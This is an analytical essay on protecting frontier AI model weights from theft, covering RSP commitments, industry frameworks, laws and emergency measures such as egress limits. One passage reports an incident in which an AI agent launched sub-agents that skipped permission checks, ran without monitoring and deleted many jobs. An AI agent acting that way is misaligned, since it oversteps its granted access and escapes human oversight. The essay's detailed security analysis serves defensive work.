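A stolen model competes with newer ones and becomes cheaper to match over time. RAND's work on algorithmic insights estimates that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $12.5 million to match two years later, even without cheaper chips. If a thief could soon train an equally good model, a theft late in the exposure window would do less damage than one at the start.

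The model can include the weights' falling value by assuming that the loss from a theft halves every eight months after the window opens. With λ = 0.4 and a 24-month window, the expected loss is then 26% of the full loss instead of 55%. Securing ahead becomes worthwhile when the full loss is about 19 times the cost of doing so, instead of 9. For a one-month upgrade, this threshold rises only from about 150 to 160, because the weights lose little value in a month. Fading value therefore roughly doubles the loss needed to justify early security when upgrades are slow, but that loss is still far smaller than the one needed when upgrades are fast.

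The cost of matching a model is a poor measure of the harm it can do. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon will give the same help two years later, even if newer models are better at everything else. A model's help with hacking is less lasting, because defenders can fix the flaws it would have used and can use newer models to find others. But many organisations are slow to update their systems, and a thief can give an old model better tools. If half the loss fades and half lasts, the break-even ratio is about 12.

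A theft also does less additional harm once comparable models are widely available, since the thief could have used one of those. The loss should therefore include only the harm caused by the thief getting the capability earlier. That harm might be small if the thief would have had an equivalent model within three months, but it could be most of the harm the model ever does if the thief is a criminal group that could not have trained or obtained one for several years. Early access also matters because defenders have had the least time to prepare at that point.

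The fading-value argument is weakest for a developer that keeps training new models. During a two-year upgrade, a leading company will probably produce several, all protected by the same inadequate security. A thief who gets in during month 20 will take the newest model rather than the one that prompted the upgrade. If each new model is as valuable as the last one was when new, the loss doesn't fade during the upgrade, and the original figures of 55% and 9 times the cost apply.

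## What developers' policies require when security is not ready

A company that would bear only a small part of the harm from a theft has too little reason to pay for early security. Safety frameworks are one attempt to make up for this. They are published policies in which a developer promises particular protections once its models reach particular abilities. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI.

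Early frameworks handled slow security upgrades with a stop rule. The developer defines dangerous abilities in advance, called capability thresholds, and sets a required level of security for each. If a model reaches a threshold before that security is ready, the developer stops training and using such models until it is.

### The stop rule on paper

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets out detailed steps using the company's own AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 security has to protect the weights from attackers such as criminal gangs, terrorists and corporate spies, so it roughly resembles RAND's SL3. Anthropic would need it for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that dramatically accelerated AI research would need at least ASL-4 security, which would have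 to stop theft by states.

If a model needs ASL-3 security and Anthropic doesn't have it yet, the policy sets these rules:

- Anthropic may use faster or simpler measures, but only if they give the same assurance as ASL-3. One example is to keep the weights in an isolated network with no other purpose.
- If no such measure is good enough, Anthropic deletes the weights.
- In the meantime, Anthropic doesn't train models that are as capable or more so, and it pauses any training run that reaches that point.

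However long its upgrade took, a developer that followed these rules would have almost no exposure window, because the weights would be either well protected or deleted. The developer would lose money and time during the delay instead of putting everyone else at risk.

A developer that stops could fall far behind its rivals. Anthropic tracks progress in "effective compute", which expresses any improvement in a model as the increase in computing power that would have produced the same gain. By its rough estimate, the effective compute of the leading models grew about 35-fold a year from 2018 to early 2024. If rivals kept up that pace while one developer stopped for m months, their effective compute would grow by a factor of 35^(m/12).

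| Length of the stop | Rivals' gain in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.5-fold |
| 10 months | 19-fold |
| 21 months | About 500-fold |
| 33 months | About 18,000-fold |

For comparison, Anthropic considered a fourfold gain enough to call a model "notably more capable" and test it again. The table overstates the loss, because a developer that stopped could still buy chips, do research on weaker models and learn from published work. Even so, a company facing a 21-month stop would have strong reasons to look for a way around its own rule.

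A footnote in version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to lower its own requirements if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protections, on the grounds that Anthropic would add little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge that risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

A developer can shorten the stop by starting its upgrade early, so the amount of notice its policy's tests would give matters. Anthropic would retest its models after a fourfold gain in effective compute, or after six months of other improvements. If effective compute grows 35-fold a year, a fourfold gain takes 4.7 months, so a model could pass one test and cross a threshold before the next. The first version of the policy also called for a safety buffer equal to a sixfold gain, which takes about six months at the same pace. Anthropic dropped the buffer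 in October 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to show how large it should be. Neither the fourfold interval nor the sixfold buffer would have been long enough for even a 10-month upgrade.

Another clause gave more warning because it required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company could show that the model was safely below it. Developers usually begin to doubt that a model is below a threshold before they can prove it has crossed, so this clause starts the upgrade sooner.

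### Anthropic's ASL-3 upgrade in 2025

Anthropic's move to ASL-3 is the best-documented case of a developer applying this kind of rule.

| Date | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Published its planned ASL-3 controls |
| 24 February 2025 | Released Claude Sonnet 3.7 under ASL-2, and then decided to use ASL-3 for its next top model |
| 14 May 2025 | Narrowed the set of insiders that ASL-3 security has to stop |
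| 22 May 2025 | Released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 |

Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the weapons threshold for ASL-2, but it had improved on some tasks that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon. Anthropic expected its next models to come close to the threshold or cross it. It decided to protect the next model so that the measures would be ready before they were needed and it could start finding their faults.

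Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on the weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 protections without having determined whether Opus 4 crossed the threshold, and reserved the right to switch them off if further tests showed they weren't needed.

The upgrade took longer than the 87 days between the two releases. When Anthropic published its planned controls in October 2024, many were already in place, and it had described one of them, two-person approval for access to the weights, in July 2023. Opus 4 launched seven months after the plan was published, so the whole upgrade took at least that long. It added more than 100 controls, mostly software, access rules and monitoring, and the measures Anthropic described did not include a shielded building or new kinds of chips. Seven months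 is therefore a useful minimum for an upgrade to about SL3, but a poor guide to the time needed for SL4.

The work was also unfinished at launch. Anthropic called its egress limits "preliminary" and hoped to tighten them until stealing the weights unnoticed would be very difficult. It was still reducing the number of exceptions to its controls. About 5.2% of its employees worked on security, just above the bottom of the 5–10% range its policy expected. Upgrade latency (L) ends only when a security level works and has passed its tests, so L probably ended after the date Anthropic switched the level on.

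Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had made the standard easier to meet. Until then, ASL-3 had required protection against all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new text also excluded every other insider working for a state and every "sophisticated" insider, defined as anyone who has or can request access to systems that process the weights. The only insiders the standard still covered were employees without such access, who are the least able to steal the weights.

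Anthropic argued that the weapons threat involves large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards, than through theft by one of the few employees who could manage it. The comparison of likelihoods is reasonable, but the argument overlooks how bad an insider theft could be. An employee who published stolen weights would give everyone the unprotected model at once, and Anthropic could fix a jailbreak but not a leak. Two-person approval still made such a theft harder. The timing looks bad, though, because Anthropic changed its standard days before it had to declare that it met it.

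Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in November 2025 that Anthropic was probably not meeting even the narrower standard. ASL-3 is supposed to stop corporate espionage teams. Anthropic's models run in data centres owned by cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, and Habryka thought a team inside one of those companies could probably take the weights. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models and had made no exceptions for cloud providers.

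Anthropic's ASL-3 report requires such partners to have equivalent controls, including approval rules and protection against insiders. These controls should work against a dishonest employee of a cloud company. They would do much less if the company itself wanted the weights, because it owns the machines, and confidential computing still had gaps against physical tampering in 2026. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because the yearly outside review that Anthropic promised covers whether it followed its procedures, not whether its security works.

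### Anthropic's change of policy in 2026

Meeting ASL-3 took Anthropic a great deal of effort, and the next step would have been much harder. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* of 24 February 2026 dropped the company's promise to take that step alone. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts SL4 security in the second group.

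The main reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to improve its security while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. Version 3.1, in April, added a clearer statement that the company can still pause whenever it thinks it should. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, kept the division between company plans and industry recommendations but rewrote the threshold for automated research.

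| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A model greatly helps expert teams to develop new biological or chemical weapons | Anthropic expects to need ASL-4 security | Anthropic keeps at least its ASL-3 protections and recommends about SL4 for the industry |
| AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Anthropic needs at least ASL-4 security | Anthropic does ambitious security research and logs all critical development work, and recommends about SL4 for the industry |
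| Security is not ready | For ASL-3: equivalent temporary measures, or else deletion of the weights and a pause in training | Anthropic publishes its assessment of the risk and its reasons for going ahead |

In two situations, Anthropic still promises to delay a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold back its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will hold back its own until its protections are as good as theirs.

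The promise to delay applies only while the developer is in the lead. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead of its rivals and needs 21 months to reach SL4. It would delay for four months and could then continue, with 17 months of the upgrade left. The lead has the same effect as a few extra months of warning, and leads in the AI industry have usually been much shorter than the time needed to reach SL4.

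Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think it was better on balance. They took the competition problem seriously and doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They preferred an open admission to a promise that the company would break or use its footnote to avoid. The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission would require expensive security work or a pause. This may be the strongest argument for the change for a developer trying to gain warning time, because a company that delays admitting a danger also delays its security upgrade.

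Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, argued that the highest security levels aren't currently possible. If reaching such a level takes two or three years, a developer that promises to stop until then is in effect promising to leave the frontier, and competitors would have little reason to believe it.

There are also good arguments against the change. Williams and Freund note that breaking a public promise to pause would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation, whereas admitting high risk in a report and going ahead anyway will not. Other companies copied Anthropic's original framework and may now copy its retreat without adopting its new risk reports. Many readers had thought the pause was binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them. Williams and Freund also think Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on competitors,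 such as spending a minimum amount on its security goals or getting board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level.

Requiring a minimum level of spending would help most with slow upgrades. The old policy did less to get these started than it appeared to, because Anthropic never clearly defined ASL-4 security and so had no clear standard to build to. The new policy has a roadmap with dated goals, which gives the company something to start on, but the goals are "not hard commitments" and Anthropic grades its own progress. A fixed budget for items with long lead times would have cost far less than a pause and would have continued regardless of what competitors did.

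### The research threshold of November 2026

The threshold for automated research in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy covers two situations. In the first, AI models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. In the second, the company observes or expects AI progress at double its normal pace, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic recommends that the industry have security of about SL4 for this threshold.

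On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's stock-market filings changed. The first, on 26 October, warned that the company might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. A week later, the company added that this had already occurred. Anthropic based the November decision on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

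It had been a close call for months whether Anthropic's models had crossed the line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that they had done so by 15 July. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's unpublished figures that progress had sped up 1.97-fold, just short of the required doubling, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the line by then.

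Counting expected progress towards a threshold gives more warning, because it allows a decision before the capability exists. But the decision does not ensure that security will be ready. By Anthropic's own standard, the weights were valuable enough to need roughly SL4 security, yet its policy sets no date for SL4 and nobody had promised one. Anthropic was still evaluating the implications. Its weight protections, as of August, did not cover state attackers or sophisticated insiders, and its July 2027 target for hardening its systems was about eight months away.

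Anthropic did slow down in another way. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks for its latest model. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a delay to the public release and limits on use by employees, while Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a delay to training. Amodei's stated reasons concerned misuse by customers and unauthorised actions by the model, such as hacking. He wanted better misuse filters and monitoring, and was prepared to extend the delay in January.

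This shows that a leading company will accept a costly delay without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But filters and monitoring are software that a company can improve in weeks, and a six-week delay would cover only about a seventh of even a 10-month security upgrade. OpenAI's pause in some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in lasted only two weeks. Neither pause is evidence that a developer would stop for a year or more to protect its weights.

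Amodei prefers a stop rule that applies to all developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include outside evaluators inside companies and limits on the pace of AI development. According to CyberScoop, one option would block the training and deployment of new models until developers had matching security safeguards, and a federal centre could decide when a pause was warranted. Within the United States, this would remove most of the competitive penalty for stopping. It would not bind foreign developers, and Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

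### Hacking ability and the 2026 models

Anthropic's thresholds don't cover hacking, the ability that improved most visibly in 2026. Version 2.2 of its policy listed cyber operations as something to keep assessing but didn't tie them to any security level, and version 3.0 removed them. Williams and Freund guess that Anthropic no longer expected hacking to lead to a catastrophe.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company. Under Anthropic's policy, no hacking score could have triggered a stop or a security upgrade. Anthropic restricted who could use the model, which limited misuse, but those restrictions would not have applied to someone who stole the weights. It also did not claim that its weight protections would stop states, the attackers most able to use the model to break into well-defended networks.

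The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a hacking category. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. The framework does not list the security controls that a Critical model needs. It requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI can satisfy much of this requirement by writing the standard quickly.

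OpenAI first applied the rule to GPT-6 Astra. When it announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out a Critical rating, it said its stricter security was still in progress. The measures included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, better protection and encryption for the weights, and more monitoring. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, two days after confirming the rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes much stronger protections against harmful hacking by the model. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that the new restrictions included encrypting checkpoints, the saved copies of the model.

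OpenAI had strengthened its security by the time of the release, but whether that was enough for a Critical model depends on the standard. In the 27 days between the announcement and the release, a company could encrypt files, cut access and isolate test systems, but it couldn't design new chips or build a shielded data centre. OpenAI may have prepared some of the slower measures earlier, since it had treated a model as High in February. But the protection of Astra's weights was well below SL4 when the model was rated Critical, unless Anthropic was badly wrong in August when it judged that no frontier developer could stop the strongest insiders and states.

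OpenAI also limited access to the model's most advanced hacking features, first to a group of testers and then to defenders, as it explained before the launch. Like Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview, these limits protect against misuse by customers but not against theft of the model. Both companies could tighten customer access within weeks, so they did that first, while protection against states remained slower to put in place.

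Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework matches its capability thresholds to RAND's security levels. The September 2025 version calls for about SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, about SL3 for AI that substantially accelerates AI research, and about SL4 for AI that could fully automate that research. The low level for hacking is surprising compared with OpenAI's treatment of Astra. A model that could break into hardened networks would be valuable to a foreign state, and SL2 would only be expected to stop most opportunistic professionals.

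Google DeepMind had also recommended its security levels for the whole industry, and warned in early 2025 that whether it adopted them itself might depend on what others did. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite therefore brought its policy closer to those of its competitors. By then, all three companies' strongest security promises depended on what the others did, so none was certain to act first.

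### What the law requires

Laws could remove that dependence by setting the same deadline for everyone, but the main rules in Europe and the United States don't set one.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories must set a security goal that covers insiders, non-state outside attackers, and any other attackers they expect. The goal must take into account their models' current and expected capabilities. Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have built. A developer that took the estimate seriously could start a slow upgrade on time if the estimate was early enough, but forecasts have often been late. The code also lets signatories introduce protections in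 stages as capabilities grow, and it does not require SL4 or any other RAND level by a certain date.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. Each developer chooses its own level of protection. Developers must report a serious safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. A theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury, and most thefts would not meet that test until long after the thief had the weights.

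SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million for a developer that fails to follow its own framework. This gives the voluntary policies some legal force, though it may encourage companies to promise less. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, as Williams and Freund point out, so its more ambitious plans don't have to appear in the document that a court would enforce. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and taking effect in January 2027, has similar rules but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

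These fines are too small to change whether a developer upgrades its security early. If an upgrade costs $1 billion, a $1 million penalty is a thousandth of the price, and a developer that never promised the upgrade would not have to pay it.

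## Emergency measures that buy time

A developer that finds a capability jump before its security is ready can take holding measures, whether or not a law or policy requires them. These are emergency steps that need hours to weeks, while a full upgrade needs months or years. The table matches the main ones to the stages of a theft.

| Measure | Stage of the theft it slows | Main cost | Can it continue while the model earns money? |
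|---|---|---|---|
| Delete spare copies | Reaching the weights | Slower recovery after a failure, and fewer sites that can serve customers | Partly, because a large service needs copies at many sites |
| Move the weights to disconnected storage | Reaching the weights and moving them out | Nobody can use the model | No |
| Cut the number of people and programs with access | Reaching the weights | Slower research and debugging | Yes |
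| Tighten egress limits | Moving the weights out | Less room for busy periods, images and audio | Yes for text, with difficulty for the rest |
| Restrict or delay use of the model | Reaching the weights and moving them out, if the developer also removes copies or lowers its limits | Lost sales and slower internal work | Only from the users who remain |
| Pause further training | None for existing weights, but no more valuable ones appear | Rivals catch up or pull ahead | Yes, from the existing model |

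Some of these measures, such as deleting spare copies of the weights, are harder to do quickly than they look, because the developer has to know where the copies are. RAND accepts that a developer at SL2 may have several untracked copies, since researchers may have put the weights on another server to work with them. At SL3, it expects a few centrally managed copies that employees can't duplicate. A developer that had properly reached SL3 could delete its spare copies in a day or two, while one at SL2 would first have to search its whole network.

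A developer cutting its access list has to decide who stays on it. For SL3, RAND suggests that at most 100 people be allowed to run their own code on the weights through an interface with limited output, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. The list also has to include people outside research, because experts told RAND that some staff in operations or legal departments may hold emergency access to every encryption key. RAND found this particularly concerning because it bypasses many other defences. Much of the popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings reads the full weights, so a developer enforcing strict limits would have to stop using it or rebuild it.

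A cheaper step is to require a review period of at least 24 hours for every change to the code that handles the weights. RAND recommends this at SL4, so that an intruder who controls two employees' computers can't propose a change and approve it overnight.

Restricting who can use a model does little to protect the weights unless the developer also removes copies. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5 for invited users and sold Claude Fable 5 to everyone, but according to rud.is, the two have identical weights and differ in their filters. A thief who took the weights from any server running the public product would therefore have had the restricted model too. Withholding a model altogether is more useful, because a model that only employees use needs fewer copies and sends out much less data. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic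 had no plans in August to release its "Model 2" outside the company.

A developer can shut off a model for all users at short notice. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone (Fortune, 2026). Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day (post reproduced in Willison, 2026).

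The shutdown lasted 19 days, during which Anthropic could still sell its older models. It was involuntary, and Anthropic objected that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The government was concerned about a possible way around the suspended models' safeguards, not theft. Switching off customers' access leaves the weights on the same servers unless the developer moves them.

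### Searching for intruders first

Emergency measures can't recover a stolen copy of the model weights, and they may fail against an intruder who is already inside. If a developer cuts its access list from 200 accounts to 20 and a spy controls one of the 20, the spy keeps access. If a spy controls the computer that an administrator uses to move the weights, the spy learns their new location. A spy who reads employees' email could learn of a planned lockdown and copy the weights before it starts.

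A developer should therefore search for intruders before it relies on the new arrangements. RAND recommends looking for signs of a break-in on every device that has access, and comparing the software on sensitive machines with a clean reference copy. The comparison would catch altered software but not a stolen password. A developer could also leave a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server and raise an alarm if anyone opens it, though many of RAND's experts thought such decoys ineffective.

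Installing every available update is not enough to keep out a state attacker. RAND cites research that found a median of five years between an attacker's discovery of a software flaw and its discovery by anyone else. An intruder who used such a flaw to get in could use it again after the developer reset every password.

A search also depends on good records, which were missing in two incidents from Anthropic's August risk report. In one, an employee gave an AI agent a task on computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and none of them was under automated monitoring. People found out only because one agent deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to check. In the other incident, a setting that turned off the biological-weapons filters for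 outside contractors also turned off the log of what the filters would have caught, and this lasted almost a year.

Detecting a breach usually takes longer than closing it. Anthropic closed the April 2026 breach by data-labelling contractors 90 minutes after learning of it, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that the company learned of it from an outside tip, after the route had been open for several weeks. Espionage intrusions are better hidden and go unnoticed for a median of about four months, so a search lasting a few days would miss many of them.

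The developer can't leave the weights exposed for months while it searches. A sensible order would be to cut off large outgoing transfers or take the weights offline within hours, then search, and only then decide which people and machines regain access. One large company evidently survived nineteen days offline, which is long enough for a first search but not a thorough one.

### Egress limits

Among measures that leave a model running, egress limits are the most likely to make a theft much slower. Weights are very large and most model outputs are small, so a cap on outgoing data can block a thief without disrupting normal use.

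Anthropic introduced preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth with its ASL-3 upgrade in May 2025, and its security systems can block traffic that uses unusual amounts of bandwidth. To set the limits, Anthropic had to find out how data left its systems, and it says this improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. It also described the limits as a step towards keeping model weights on isolated networks.

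In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said only that the limits made the theft of multi-terabyte weights "more time-consuming and detectable", without giving a rate. The August report still lists them among ten controls, but Anthropic removed its caveats on six of the ten from the public version, and rud.is notes that readers can't tell which six. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how long the limits would delay a thief.

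Anthropic's limits work at the network level, so an intruder who gained control of the network equipment might be able to raise them. A hardware limit, such as a cable that can't carry more than a certain rate, doesn't have this weakness. RAND's SL4 calls for hardware limits on all continuous connections out of the protected systems, allowing a total outflow of perhaps 5% of the size of the weights per year, though RAND says finding the right number needs more research. In the SL5 Standard, Thiergart and colleagues put a hardware cap around each weight enclave, so that the cap works even if nobody notices a theft attempt. They set no figure and leave each developer to choose one based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

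According to the standard, a cap on outbound data works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. If it isn't, the developer needs other controls. A popular public service may not meet that condition. Rough estimates put the text that a large AI service sends its users at about a terabyte a day, and some go as high as ten terabytes a day for a single data centre. A cap that let through a terabyte a day would also let through a one-terabyte model in a day.

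Compressing the text would let the developer lower the cap. The same small language model runs on both sides of the boundary and can predict much of each reply, so the sender transmits only the information needed to correct its predictions. In 2026 tests on real chatbot conversations, a general-purpose model cut the text to about 18% of its size, and versions tuned to the topic of the conversation cut it to about 9%. The developer could then lower the cap in proportion, which would increase the worst-case theft time from one day to about five or ten.

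The table gives the shortest time in which a thief using the entire allowance could steal a one-terabyte model under different caps. The thief can also compress the model, so the last two columns assume five- to sixteen-fold compression, the range that seemed reasonable to plan for.

| Cap on outgoing data | Full copy | Copy compressed 5-fold | Copy compressed 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte a day (ordinary text) | 1 day | 5 hours | 90 minutes |
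| 200 gigabytes a day (text compressed about 5-fold) | 5 days | 1 day | 7.5 hours |
| 100 gigabytes a day (text compressed about 10-fold) | 10 days | 2 days | 15 hours |
| 5% of the weights a year (RAND's SL4 example) | 20 years | 4 years | 15 months |
| 1% of the weights a year (RAND's SL3 example for researchers) | 100 years | 20 years | 6 years |

The figures in days are worst cases because they assume a thief uses the whole allowance, which would leave no room for customers, and somebody would notice the service failing. A thief who took only 5% of the 100-gigabyte cap to avoid attention would need 200 days for a full copy, or 40 days for a copy compressed fivefold. At 5% of the one-terabyte cap, the full copy would take 20 days and the compressed one 4 days. Compressing the text therefore also slows a patient thief, but not by enough to cover an upgrade of 10 months or more.

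The annual caps could last through an upgrade, but a thief might get around them by compressing the weights. At 5% a year, a copy compressed 16-fold would be out in 15 months, before a 21-month upgrade had finished. To allow for this, RAND advises developers to set limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are, since a thief might copy only four bits of each number. Many large models also consist of partly separate sub-networks, and a quarter of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous abilities.

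RAND reports a "heated debate" among its experts about these limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and easy to combine with legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to that work. The two sides may have been thinking of different uses of a model.

For internal research, strict limits look practical. RAND suggests a monthly quota of one gigabyte per researcher, on the grounds that nobody can read more than about 100 bits a second. One researcher sending out nothing but weights would need 83 years to copy a one-terabyte model. RAND would also cap the number of accounts with a quota, for example at 50. The cap matters because an intruder who controlled all 50 could take the same model in 20 months, or in five if a four-bit copy of a 16-bit model was good enough.

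For a public service, the sceptics have the stronger case. RAND's cap of 5% of the model's size a year would let a one-terabyte model send out about 137 megabytes a day. A large service sends out several thousand times that much in text alone, so a developer could not keep the cap and sell the model widely. Models that produce images or speech send out still more data.

Thiergart and colleagues expect that the companies needing SL5 will mostly be those close to fully automating AI research, whose models would earn more from that work than from customers. They suggest that a developer using its best model mainly for its own research keep data-heavy programs inside the enclave and send out only results. For example, the developer could strip out the model's long reasoning before a reply leaves, or have the model write a short plan for a weaker model outside the enclave to carry out. A developer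 that had not prepared for this could not build it in a few weeks.

### What a lower theft rate is worth

Emergency measures lower λ, the rate of successful thefts during the exposure window, without shortening the window. With a 24-month upgrade and no warning, halving λ from 0.4 to 0.2 a year cuts the chance of theft from 55% to 33%, the same reduction as finishing the upgrade a year earlier.

| Upgrade latency | Chance of theft at λ = 0.4 | At λ = 0.2 | At λ = 0.1 |
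|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 28% | 15% | 8% |
| 21 months | 50% | 30% | 16% |
| 24 months | 55% | 33% | 18% |
| 33 months | 67% | 42% | 24% |

Nobody has measured how much holding measures reduce λ, so the halving is an assumption. It requires the measures to stop half of the thefts that would otherwise succeed. That is plausible if most thieves would send the weights out over a network, but unlikely if most would recruit an employee to carry a drive out of the building.

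Holding measures cut the chance of theft most, in percentage points, when upgrades are slow. The developer also pays for them only after finding that the model needs them, unlike security built as a precaution. If a theft would cost $10 billion, a 22-point cut in the chance of theft is worth $2.2 billion, or about $92 million for each month of a two-year upgrade. Locking the model away would remove the whole 55% risk, which is worth about $230 million a month. A company would therefore keep the model running if it counted only that loss and made more than $230 million a month from the model. If the harm to other people were ten times as large, the model would have to be worth more than $2.5 billion a month to society to justify leaving it exposed.

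Good holding measures also weaken the case for a high precautionary default. With λ at 0.2 during the wait, the break-even ratio rises from 9 to about 15, not counting the cost of the holding measures. Early security is still the better choice for someone who expects a loss of 50 times its cost.

The calculation treats thefts as random events spread over the window, which suits outside attackers but not a spy who is already in place. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that there is such a spy, who will take the weights unless caught. Over 24 months, the total chance of theft is 64% with no measures and 46% with measures that halve λ. Adding a search that finds the spy half the time lowers the total to 40%.

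Speed also matters more against insiders than against outsiders. If the developer takes three weeks to put its measures in place, the delay adds less than one percentage point to the risk of theft by outsiders. But a spy inside the company who needs ten days would finish the theft before the measures started.

### How the measures wear off

A developer gets the full benefit of emergency measures only by keeping them in place for the whole upgrade. If λ stays at 0.2 for six months and then returns to 0.4, the chance of theft over 24 months is 50%, slightly below the 55% with no measures. If λ instead rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.4 over the 24 months, the chance is 45%.

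Commercial growth tends to make model weights harder to protect. In 2026 Anthropic doubled one of the main usage limits for paying subscribers to Claude Code, its programming tool, and raised limits for businesses that use its Opus models. It also took over all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a data centre built by xAI with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Each increase in traffic requires a higher cap on outgoing data or better compression, and each new site that runs the model needs another copy of the weights. In its August risk report, Anthropic expected its weights to become harder to protect as new computing capacity came online from providers with uneven security.

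According to the same report, verifying customers more strictly and making models harder to imitate from their answers also make stealing the weights more attractive to anyone who wants the model without safeguards. A developer that responds to a jump by limiting customers, the quickest measure, therefore has more reason to tighten its egress limits and access list at the same time.

Companies' self-imposed delays, such as OpenAI's with Astra, have lasted only weeks. The measures most likely to last for two years are those that customers barely notice, such as a short access list, few copies of the model, slow code review and a cap on outgoing data that leaves room for ordinary text. Keeping a model in disconnected storage protects it better than any of these measures, but its owner always has a reason to bring it back into use.

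## Upgrade paths built in advance and switched on later

Holding measures make a theft less likely during the exposure window, but the window still lasts as long as the upgrade takes. A developer can shorten it by building the slow parts of the upgrade years ahead and leaving the disruptive parts until a model needs them. After a capability jump, the window then lasts only as long as activation takes.

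It makes sense to build the slow parts of a security upgrade in advance and switch on the disruptive parts later, because they are mostly different parts. A shielded room takes a long time to build but hardly changes how anyone works. A ban on interactive coding near the weights can be announced in a day but slows researchers every day after that. A developer that does both right away works under the ban for months before any model needs it, while one that delays both has to wait for the room to be built once a model does.

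### The SL5 Task Force

The SL5 Task Force is the main attempt to prepare such a path. It began in March 2025 as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit. Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, leads the task force with Thiergart. Two months after it began, Thiergart described a group of about 40 people from across the industry who hoped to make SL5 available to US developers within three years. By March 2026, the technical side alone had 100 members.

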